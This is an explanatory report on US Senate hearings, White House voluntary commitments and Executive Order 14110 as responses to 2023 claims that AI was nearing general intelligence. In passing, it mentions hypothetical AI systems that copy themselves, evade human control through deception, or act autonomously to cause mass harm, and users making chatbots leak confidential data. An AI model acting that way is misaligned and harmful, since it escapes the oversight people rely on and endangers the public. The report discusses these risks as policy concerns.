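# How US policymakers responded in 2023 to claims that AI was close to human-level general intelligence

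## What was being claimed about GPT-4 and AGI in early 2023

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches or exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. The US Senate and the White House took up the issue in the spring of 2023, after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model and several prominent researchers and company heads began saying that human-level AI might be only years away. Over the rest of that year, senators held hearings, the White House collected promises from companies, and the president signed an executive order. How well those measures fitted the claims depends on the claim, because people were making at least three and often conflated them.

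GPT-4 was a large language model, a program that OpenAI trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). It took in text and images and produced text. The best models of late 2026 are far more capable, working as agents and often finishing software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Enthusiasts quoted GPT-4's score on a simulated bar exam, which OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) put in the top 10% of test takers. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored in the bottom 10%. The report's abstract also described GPT-4 as "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios". Sceptics quoted this and other limitations that OpenAI disclosed, which the survey *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) recounts, including that the model made things up and could not learn from experience once in use.

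### What people meant by AGI

People arguing about AGI in 2023 did not share a definition of it. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) defined it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, spoke of "human-level cognition", which is a lower bar. According to Axios' *Where AI evolves from here* (2023), the Microsoft researchers who studied GPT-4 required broad abilities at or above human level, including reasoning, planning and learning from experience. A senator who heard that AGI was near therefore could not know which definition was meant or what would count as meeting it.

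How close GPT-4 was to AGI depends heavily on how AGI is defined. A later paper, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), defines it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper scores AI systems out of ten on each of ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that underlies most modern intelligence tests. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100, including 8 points for general knowledge, 6 for reading and writing, and none for on-the-spot reasoning, long-term memory storage, vision or hearing. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, scored 57, still with a zero for storing new memories.

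Because the weights are equal, a system that is brilliant at mathematics can earn only ten points for it. Somebody who counted individual tasks instead could take the same phrase, "well-educated adult", and conclude that AGI had already arrived. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) critiques an argument of that form. The human side of the comparison also needs defining. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a 2026 framework, proposes testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, under the same conditions as the machine. Nobody in the 2023 debate could point to anything so definite. Gary Marcus, Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio disagreed about a good deal in 2023, but all three later put their names to the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which suggests that agreement on a definition was possible.

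### Three separate claims

The boldest claim was that GPT-4 was already an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, made it in March 2023 in a 155-page paper called "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". They gave the model unfamiliar problems and examined its answers closely. The New York Times described several of these tests in a story that the Khaleej Times reprinted as *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*. Asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, GPT-4 proposed setting the eggs on the book in three spaced rows and laying the laptop on top as a flat platform for the bottle and nail. In another test, GPT-4 wrote a program that drew a unicorn. The researchers then deleted the code that drew the horn and asked GPT-4 to turn the drawing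 back into a unicorn, which it did.

The unicorn is probably the better test. A model might reproduce a whole drawing from its training data, but to restore a missing horn it has to identify which part of the code draws the head.

A handful of striking answers is weak evidence of general intelligence, and the Microsoft team partly conceded this. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University pointed out that they had called their own approach subjective and informal. They had also tested an early version of GPT-4 that outsiders could not use, so nobody else could repeat the work. The model also fell short of their own definition, since it did not learn from experience and, as they acknowledged, could not reliably plan complex tasks. The paper does support a more modest finding, close to the one The Decoder drew from it, that GPT-4 was more general than earlier models. Bubeck and his colleague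 Peter Lee said they chose the word "sparks" to capture other researchers' imagination. The New York Times story brought it to a much wider audience on 16 May, the day of the first Senate hearing.

A second claim was about timing. OpenAI's February post gave no date and said progress "could hit a wall". The company's leaders were more specific by 22 May, when Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that it was "conceivable" that within ten years AI systems would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. They were describing superintelligence, which they defined as systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". A reader could fairly infer that AGI would come sooner, although calling the outcome "conceivable" was a weak claim.

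The most influential forecast probably came from Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. He left Google at the start of May so he could speak freely. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* relays an interview in which he said he had thought human-level AI was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. The Next Web's *When will AGI arrive?* (2023) gives his new estimate as "five to 20 years but without much confidence".

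Hinton's reasons appear in Hamilton (2023), *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*. The human brain has about 100 trillion connections and the technology behind ChatGPT had at most about one trillion, yet by his estimate GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any single person. Hinton thought these systems might therefore have a better learning algorithm than the brain. They could also share what they learned with their copies almost instantly, which people cannot do. This is a serious argument that digital systems might overtake people, but it does not show when, and the figures of five and twenty years were Hinton's judgement.

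Others with similar credentials had different views on when AGI might arrive. Hassabis said it could be "just a few years, maybe within a decade away". Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, thought it implausible that anyone could know how many years or decades it would take. The Next Web also noted that the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon had predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do.

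Bengio also best illustrates why the third claim, that advanced AI could endanger humanity whenever it came, does not depend on the second. He would not put a date on human-level AI, but on 30 May he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, that called reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists Hinton and the heads of three leading labs: Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories.

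The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* contains no date, no definition of AGI and no policy. Leaving these out was deliberate, or at least convenient for the organisers, who explain on the statement's page that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to make the number of worried experts common knowledge. They succeeded in that. The list of names is evidence about expert opinion, but legislators can learn little from it about how large the risk is or what to do about it.

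### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium". During the pause, the labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, with independent audits, strict enough to make any system that followed them safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

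The letter also has a list of longer-term requests to policymakers, and much of the later argument in Washington was over items on it:

- regulatory authorities dedicated to AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarks and similar methods for telling synthetic material from real
- auditing and certification
- legal liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for safety research
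- institutions to cope with economic and political disruption

The signatories cited the "Sparks" paper and OpenAI's technical report to support their statement that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks." They also quoted OpenAI's February remark that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and replied, "That point is now."

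The Future of Life Institute's open letter was aimed at the next generation of models. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the organisers explained that they did not want to stop AI research in general or withdraw products already on sale. They referred there to models "larger than GPT-4", while the letter has "more powerful", which is a different test. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, objected that it was unclear what counted as more powerful. Either test was hard for an outsider to apply because OpenAI had published neither GPT-4's architecture nor its training data. A legal moratorium would have needed a measurable threshold. In May, OpenAI's leaders suggested one possibility, based on capability "or resources like compute", meaning the computing power that goes into a system.

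More than 1,000 people, including Elon Musk, signed the open letter within days, and the count eventually passed 31,000, but no leading lab paused. In their May post, OpenAI's leaders wanted the strictest rules to apply to much later systems. They proposed an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect and restrict superintelligence projects, and they wanted to exempt models below a high threshold from audits and licences (government permission to build or release a model). They wrote that the risks of existing systems were comparable to those of other internet technologies.

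### The sceptics

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, wrote within a day or so of the "Sparks" paper that GPT-4 had little to do with AGI. He said it still made things up, was still unreliable, and had the same kinds of strengths and weaknesses as before. He also thought the paper's central claim was untestable, because knowing whether a model has reasoned its way to an answer requires knowing whether the answer was in its training data, and only OpenAI knew that. Despite his doubts about AGI, Marcus was worried about AI. He argued that if companies would not open such powerful and unreliable systems to scrutiny, society should consider shutting the projects down.

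Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in the AI Snake Oil essay *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* that the alarm was aimed at the wrong things. They wrote that tests designed for people reveal little about how useful a model is in practice, and that the letter's backers had believed OpenAI's publicity while appearing to criticise it. They then set a present harm against each of the letter's fears. In response to the fear of floods of propaganda, they pointed to careless use, such as the news site CNET's use of an automated tool to draft 77 financial articles, 41 of which were later found to contain errors. The letter also raised the end of all work, and they pointed instead to the people who filtered toxic material for ChatGPT for less than two dollars an hour. On the fear of losing control of civilisation, they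 replied that users were already getting chatbots to leak confidential details.

They also objected on practical grounds. Nuclear weapons are expensive and few people can build them, but the knowledge of how to build language models had already spread, and a compressed GPT-3-class model would run on a 2020 laptop. They preferred to apply product safety and consumer protection law to each use of AI separately. The objection is strong against a general ban on language models but weaker against what the letter's signatories asked for, since very few companies had the resources to train something beyond GPT-4 in 2023.

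Several researchers whose work the letter cited also objected. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell had written a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models, which is the first work cited in the letter's footnotes. They endorsed some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, but found them "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In the DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose cited paper dealt with catastrophic risks including nuclear war, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that AI "does not need to reach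 human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks". If she was right, a government could take catastrophic risks from AI seriously without holding any view on AGI.

Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, replied that people should take short-term and long-term risks seriously together. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said it was sensible to consider unlikely events with devastating consequences. A legislature can in principle do both, but the sceptics worried about where attention would go and who would direct it. When the extinction statement appeared, signed by several of the people who control AI, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) answered in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks of a technology have historically come from the people who control it.

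The sceptics described GPT-4 fairly accurately, and its later score of 27 out of 100 is consistent with their description. But in the spring of 2023, nobody could tell from examining GPT-4 how fast its successors would improve.

### Government actions, May to December 2023

- **16 May:** first hearing on AI oversight before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law
- **21 July:** voluntary commitments by seven AI companies at the White House
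- **25 July:** second hearing before the same subcommittee
- **12 September:** eight more companies join the voluntary commitments
- **13 September:** first of Senator Chuck Schumer's AI Insight Forums
- **30 October:** President Joe Biden's executive order on AI
- **6 December:** last of the nine Insight Forums

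## The Senate Judiciary hearings of May and July 2023

Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law in 2023, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. On 16 May, thirteen senators spent nearly three hours questioning Altman, Marcus and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. On 25 July, only five senators came to hear Amodei, Bengio and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who studies how people could keep control of machines more capable than themselves.

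Few senators used the term "AGI". In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the published record of the May hearing, Mazie Hirono of Hawaii is the only senator who says it, and the only use of "superhuman" is by Blumenthal, who was quoting Altman. In the July record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's second *Oversight of A.I* volume (2024), no senator says "AGI", and Blumenthal says "superhuman" four times, once in a joke about China. Word counts are a crude guide, because a senator could have extreme dangers in mind without using either term. John Kennedy of Louisiana, for example, asked the May witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might kill everybody, and then asked for two or three rules in plain English.

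### How AGI came up in May

In his first round of questions, Blumenthal quoted Altman's view that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, adding that mass unemployment was his own biggest nightmare. Altman answered the question about jobs, saying that GPT-4 was a tool, not a creature, that it was good at tasks rather than whole jobs, and that the jobs of the future would be better.

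Blumenthal had directed the question towards the labour market, and Altman had not immediately raised other fears. Marcus told the senators that he did not think Altman's worst fear was employment, and that Altman had not said what it was. Altman then said he feared that his industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that if the technology went wrong it could go "quite wrong". He did not mention extinction, although he signed the statement about it two weeks later.

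Marcus gave the only date for AGI at the May hearing. He said AGI would eventually replace a large share of human jobs but was not close, "maybe let's say it's 50 years". He meant this as a round figure, not a worked-out forecast. He thought AGI was distant because existing systems were unreliable, reasoned poorly and could not really plan. When Blumenthal later asked about AI that improves itself, Marcus said it could happen in two years or in twenty.

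The clearest link between AGI and policy came in Altman's exchange with Hirono. She had been asking about a fake picture of Donald Trump's arrest and could not see how a licensing scheme would deal with a technology as varied as AI. Altman agreed that labelling such images needed no new agency. Licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today", he said, but for the approach to AGI, which might take a long time. Hirono agreed and asked Marcus what kind of scheme would suit AGI. He proposed a review like the Food and Drug Administration's, in which developers would have to show that benefits outweigh harms. But his example was an existing program, Auto-GPT, which connected a language model to the internet, and he worried about its cybersecurity risks.

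Altman's answer to Hirono narrowed his licensing proposal considerably, and other senators could easily have missed this. When Lindsey Graham of South Carolina had asked whether "these tools you're creating" should need a licence, Altman had said yes. His written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), recommends licensing or registration above "a crucial threshold of capabilities" but does not define that threshold. It mentions AGI mainly as OpenAI's mission and gives no date for achieving it.

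### A pause, a licence or a lawsuit

In his last round of questions in May, Hawley asked about the pause letter, which he described as a call to stop all AI development for six months. Marcus, who had signed it, corrected him, saying the letter covered only systems like GPT-5. But Marcus also said he had taken it "spiritually, not literally". He wanted to hold back deployment to something like 100 million people until the developer had made a good case that the system was safe.

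Altman objected to a fixed period because nobody had said what would happen after the six months. He preferred audits and safety standards that a model would have to pass before training. He said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. By his account, the company would do roughly what the letter asked, but without outside verification or any promise from its rivals. Montgomery doubted that a pause was practical, and none of the three witnesses backed a halt to development.

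The senators were not keen on a pause in AI development either. Blumenthal said that adversaries were moving ahead and that a flat stop would amount to "sticking our head in the sand". Cory Booker of New Jersey said nobody would pause because there was no enforcement body, and Marcus agreed. Congress could have created such a body. In July Blumenthal said again that he did not think a pause would happen, and compared the industry to a gold rush. He did not ask that day's witnesses whether they wanted a pause.

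Licensing had much more support. Graham compared AI to nuclear power plants, which need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and wanted an agency that could grant and revoke AI licences. Altman and Marcus agreed, and Peter Welch of Vermont later made the same comparison. Montgomery did not think a new agency was needed. IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest, and to rely on existing regulators. Graham told her he could not understand how anyone could think perhaps the most transformative technology ever did not need its own agency.

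A weakness in the nuclear comparison emerged only in July. Russell explained that reactor designers once had to show that a major core accident would happen no more than once in 10,000 years, and that the standard had since risen to once in 10 million. He said they could do this because they understood their materials and designs, while AI researchers were in the "infant stages" of a similar understanding. Amodei warned that without ways of measuring whether a danger was present, the regulatory apparatus would be "a rubber stamp". A licensing agency set up in 2023 would have had to grant or refuse licences without reliable tests.

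Hawley distrusted agencies and proposed lawsuits instead, asking, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" He wanted anyone harmed by generative AI to have a federal right to sue the company. Altman asked whether people couldn't sue already. Marcus said litigation could take a decade and that existing law had gaps, for instance over misinformation produced in bulk. Hawley asked Marcus whether he thought courts were slower than Congress, and argued that the threat of a $100 billion claim would change a company's behaviour before any case was decided.

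Hawley had a point about deterrence, and a right to sue works well for harms with an identifiable victim, such as false medical advice or a faked voice. It works much less well for the dangers that Altman had connected with AGI. A company cannot pay more than it is worth, so the prospect of damages beyond that amount adds little to deter a catastrophe.

### The dates offered in July

The July witnesses talked much more about advanced AI than the May witnesses. Russell gave the only definition of AGI at either hearing, which was close to the usual one and also appears in *AI Regulation*, the text of his opening statement. He thought that large language models were not AGI but were a piece of the puzzle, and that researchers did not yet know the piece's shape or how it fitted. He said many researchers saw AGI "on the horizon", but gave no date.

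Bengio said that he and other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could come "within a few years or decades". He put the short end of that range at about five years, which worried him because governments would need longer to prepare.

Amodei made the most specific forecast, though it concerned biological weapons rather than AGI. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help people misuse biology. Some steps in making a biological weapon can't be found on Google or in textbooks, which protects the public. Anthropic found that the AI tools of 2023 could fill in some of those steps, though incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating from existing systems, Amodei saw a substantial risk that AI would fill in all of them within two to three years, enabling many more people to carry out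 large attacks. He expected truly autonomous systems to take longer, but said the time "might not be a whole lot more than that". He urged Congress to have restraints in place by 2025 or 2026.

Blumenthal treated these forecasts as one. He said of "superhuman AI", "I think all of you agree we're not decades away", but "perhaps just a couple of years away". He imagined an AI that would, on its own, develop a pandemic virus or decide to poison Washington's water supply.

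Blumenthal's summary overstated how soon the witnesses expected superhuman AI and how much they agreed. The figure of two or three years was Amodei's, and it was for people misusing AI that need not be superhuman. In his reply to Blumenthal, Amodei again separated this danger from that of autonomous models, which he put later. Bengio opened with "I completely agree", which may have added to the misunderstanding, but he said the timing was very uncertain. It could be a few years or "a couple of decades", he said, because research is impossible to predict. Russell didn't mention dates in his answer. Blumenthal's error mattered for policy because screening a model for help with bioweapons is a different job from keeping control of a system that acts by itself.

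Amodei's date has held up best. In May 2025, almost two years after he testified, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against helping people make biological and similar weapons. The company had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require them, but it could no longer rule that out. This precaution gives his forecast some support, though it came from his own company and does not show that AI could by then supply every missing step.

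He was vaguer about autonomous systems, but the Senate has since taken up that concern. On 30 September 2026, Hawley chaired a hearing where he proposed making companies liable for attacks by their AI agents (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026).

The other dates are harder to judge. Blumenthal's couple of years ended in mid-2025, and that year's GPT-5 was still well short of AGI on the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, let alone superhuman. But it scored about twice as high as GPT-4 on that definition, which Marcus endorsed, so his 50 years now looks far too long. Bengio's range begins in 2028 and ends decades from now. A forecast that wide is hard to get wrong, but it was probably the most honest description of what anyone knew in 2023.

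### What took up most of the time

Of the thirteen senators at the May hearing, only Blumenthal, Kennedy and Hirono brought up AGI, superhuman AI or human extinction in their main round of questions. Hawley asked whether campaigns could use language models to predict and manipulate voters. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota described how ChatGPT had drafted a tweet sending voters to a made-up address when asked about long lines at a polling place in Bloomington. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked who would pay Garth Brooks if a machine imitated his songs, and Jon Ossoff of Georgia warned Altman to address children's safety early.

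Near the end of the hearing, Marcus said they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk". Altman thought they were right to spend most of the time on current risks, but said more capable systems were "maybe not super far" off and needed discussion too. Blumenthal agreed that the danger might be closer than many people appreciated. A few minutes later, Hawley listed harms that he said AI could cause "even in its current form": lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of behaviour and opinion, and damage to elections. *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), from Hawley's office, likewise covers elections, privacy and lawsuits but does not mention AGI.

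The balance was different in July. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) praised a "substantive discussion of existential risks". Its quotations are accurate, but they come mostly from the witnesses and Blumenthal. Blumenthal first asked about threats to the 2024 election, just after Russell had recalled Alan Turing's warning that machines would take control. Klobuchar asked about deepfakes and telephone scams. Blackburn complained that the singer Martina McBride had to refresh a Spotify country playlist 13 times before it offered a song by a woman.

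Hawley focused on corporate power, China and labour. He said his "true nightmare" was a few corporations and governments controlling AI. He pressed Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic, which press reports put at $300 million and at least 10%, and asked what a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would do to the supply of AI chips. He also read out the average pay of Kenyan workers who had screened violent and sexual material for ChatGPT, between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour.

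Senators at both hearings expressed regret over how Congress had handled social media. Blumenthal said in May that Congress had "failed to meet the moment", and several colleagues of both parties said much the same. They often had in mind Section 230, a 1996 provision that shields websites from liability for what their users post. This regret gave the senators a reason to hurry that did not depend on any forecast about AGI. It also led them to see AI as the next consumer product from the same large companies, with liability and the protection of children as the obvious remedies. Altman objected that AI was not social media and needed a different response, but senators continued to compare the two.

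### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

Hawley had circulated five principles in June, which Axios' *Scoop* (2023) described as focused on corporate guardrails. He and Blumenthal then introduced a short bill to deny AI companies the protection of Section 230, and on 8 September they announced a broader plan for legislation. The plan is barely a page long in the copy held by AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents (*Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, 2023).

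The framework combined Graham's approach with Hawley's. An independent oversight body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would have to test its models before deployment, manage risks, control its data and report serious incidents. The body could also audit the company. People harmed by AI could sue, and Section 230 would not protect the company. The rest of the framework covered export controls, transparency, and protections for consumers and children.

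The framework gives GPT-4 as its example of a general-purpose model and does not mention AGI or superhuman AI. Altman had told Hirono that models of this kind did not need a licence, but the framework would have required one. It also left out some of the more ambitious ideas from July. Blumenthal had wanted the new agency to fund research into countermeasures against out-of-control AI, but under the framework it would only monitor technical and economic developments. In July he had used "safety brakes", a term from Microsoft, for the ability to shut down a system that was spreading like a virus. In the framework, the term means telling people when AI is making a decision about them and letting them ask for a human review.

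The main objection to licensing was regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Marcus had described one form of it to Welch in May, in which the rules look like action to the public but are so burdensome that only big companies can comply, and small competitors disappear. Hawley described another, in which the companies end up controlling the agency, and said this had been the history of American agencies for a hundred years. Altman's enthusiasm for licensing did not ease the suspicion, since OpenAI could afford to comply more easily than almost any other company.

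Altman replied that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, and that start-ups, independent researchers and open-source projects should face lighter rules. This is a good answer to the first form of capture if the threshold is high enough. It does not help with the second, because an agency that licenses only a handful of companies will deal with the same people year after year and depend on them for expertise. Blumenthal, a former prosecutor and state attorney general, told the May witnesses that "you guys will run circles around" an agency that lacks money and scientists of its own.

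The framework dealt better with the risk that industry would capture the agency than with the risk that licensing would favour large companies. It proposed strict conflict-of-interest rules for the agency's staff and suggested letting state attorneys general enforce the law too. Private lawsuits would be a further check, which Blumenthal had recommended in July for this reason. But the framework lacked the exemption that had made Altman's reply persuasive. It set no threshold of size, computing power or capability, so a small company making facial recognition software would have needed a licence just as OpenAI would.

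At a hearing on 12 September, Blumenthal said he hoped for legislation by the end of the year. According to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*, he also recalled asking Altman about his greatest fear, and described his own nightmare, unemployment. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted news reports that a bill would follow. Congress never enacted the licensing system. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker*, a selective list updated in August 2026, includes one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. That act deals with intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes, which were among the harms the framework would have prohibited.

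The two senators kept working together and later introduced a bill that would require developers to submit advanced systems for government testing before deployment (MacKenzie, *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*). Hawley called the bill "pretty modest", according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026). An idea close to licensing returned in September 2026, when Senate negotiators were considering a power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

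## The White House commitments of July and the executive order of October 2023

While senators debated licences and lawsuits, the White House asked companies for voluntary commitments, which it could get without Congress. On 21 July 2023, four days before the second Judiciary hearing, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight of them. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) groups them under safety, security and trust.

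| Purpose | What the companies promised | Limited to models beyond the 2023 frontier? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Red teaming by their own staff and outside experts | Yes |
| Safety | Sharing information about risks with governments and each other | No |
| Security | Protecting unreleased model weights from theft | Yes |
| Security | Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | Yes |
| Trust | Watermarking or otherwise identifying AI-generated audio and images | Yes |
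| Trust | Publishing reports on what models can and cannot do | Yes |
| Trust | Research on bias, privacy and other societal risks | No |
| Trust | Supporting AI work on problems such as cancer and climate change | No |

Red teaming means testing a model by trying to make it behave dangerously or break its rules. Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run a copy of the model.

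Most of the commitments did not cover models already on the market, including GPT-4, which had started the argument. Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it applied only to "generative models that are overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier.

The pause letter had covered almost the same models, but the White House wanted labs to test them, protect their weights and publish a report rather than halt work on them. Mitchell's objection to the letter also applied to the commitments, which included no way to tell whether one model was "overall more powerful" than another.

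The clause also had a loophole, because most of the promises would not apply if a company released a model that was its own best but weaker than GPT-4. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the comparison to the "current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". This made more sense for the new signatories, which included IBM, Adobe and Salesforce.

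The dangers that the commitments list for red teams to examine include a model's capacity to copy itself and to control physical systems, as well as bias and help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. Some of these abilities had worried Bengio and Russell. The commitments do not mention AGI, and the White House took no position in them on when human-level AI would arrive.

At the July hearing, Blumenthal praised the president for acting but called the commitments "unspecific and unenforceable". He complained that on the most serious issues the companies had only said they would give attention to the problem. The text supports his complaint, since it committed companies to "give significant attention" to self-replication and the other dangers, but none of the eight promises required them to hold back a model that did badly. The White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards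 binding obligations.

### Whether the companies kept their promises

The most thorough check came from Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They used the White House's wording to break the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and scored 16 companies, the last of which, Apple, signed in July 2024. A company got a point only if the researchers found evidence in material the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each item independently and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

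The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, which is impossible with eleven zeros and no full marks.) They did best on watermarking, with 92%, although companies that made no audio or image models got those points automatically. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for all the listed dangers, and only those two got the point for sharing information with the government.

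A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, not necessarily that the company broke its promise. The companies had agreed to publish reports on their models but not proof that they had kept their other promises, and a company has good reason not to describe how it guards its weights. Still, each point for weight security went to at least one company, so some disclosure was evidently possible.

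The scores also don't measure how much the promises changed companies' behavior. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but Wang and colleagues attributed this to market incentives. Their main criticism was that the White House had created no way to monitor the commitments. Blumenthal's two adjectives fit well, because the researchers had trouble agreeing on what some of the promises meant.

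### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order of 30 October went further by making some duties compulsory. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) takes up 36 pages in the Federal Register, and much of it deals with issues raised by AI already in use, including discrimination in hiring and housing, fraud, privacy and the treatment of workers. The rules for the most capable models are in section 4.

Those rules depend on a new term, the "dual-use foundation model". This is a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (another word for weights), that works in a wide range of contexts. It must also perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it performs very well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples:

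- making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
- permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation"

A model that could help someone build a weapon met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, such as training it to refuse.

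Neither the definitions nor the reporting rules mention AGI. The example about evading human control comes closest to the fears that Blumenthal had described in July, but a model could fit it without human-level ability at every task. Defining models by the harm they could do was sensible because the government did not have to decide what AGI was, and officials could prepare for dangerous systems regardless of when they expected human-level AI.

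The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing these models or intended to. Each company would have to describe its training plans and how it protected the training process from sophisticated attackers. It would also have to report who held the model weights, how the weights were secured, and the results of its red-teaming. Until the government wrote testing guidance, these results would have to include any tests the company had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication. Anyone with a very large computing cluster would have to report its location and total computing power.

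The reporting rules required companies only to inform the government. Unlike the licensing that Altman and Blumenthal wanted, they set no standard that a model had to meet and gave officials no power to stop a release.

Biden had no new law to rely on, so he used existing ones. For American developers, the order cites the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require information and production from companies for national defence. The order therefore describes the aim as ensuring the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". The law was an awkward fit because the government mostly wanted to learn about hazards rather than secure a supply.

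The order directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could potentially be used for cyberattacks. The legal basis for these rules was a national emergency over malicious cyber activity that President Obama had declared in 2015. Using existing powers was quick, but it meant that a later president could cancel the requirements by signing another order.

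### What 10²⁶ operations meant

Officials could not know whether a model was dangerous before it was trained, so the order set provisional thresholds based on computing power, which Commerce could replace and was supposed to update regularly. The reporting rules would apply to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The cluster rule covered machines in a single data centre, linked at over 100 gigabits a second, with a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations a second.

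At its peak speed, a cluster that just met the test would take 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach the main threshold, and about 17 minutes to reach the biological threshold. Real training runs are slower. At 40% of peak speed, for example, the cluster would take about 29 days to reach the main threshold.

A developer with a cluster a tenth of that size could reach 10²⁶ operations in about 116 days at peak speed, and would have to report the model but not the cluster. The provisional test for foreign customers was looser because it required both 10²⁶ operations and a cluster of the specified size, so a customer could have trained the same model more slowly on a smaller cluster without triggering a report.

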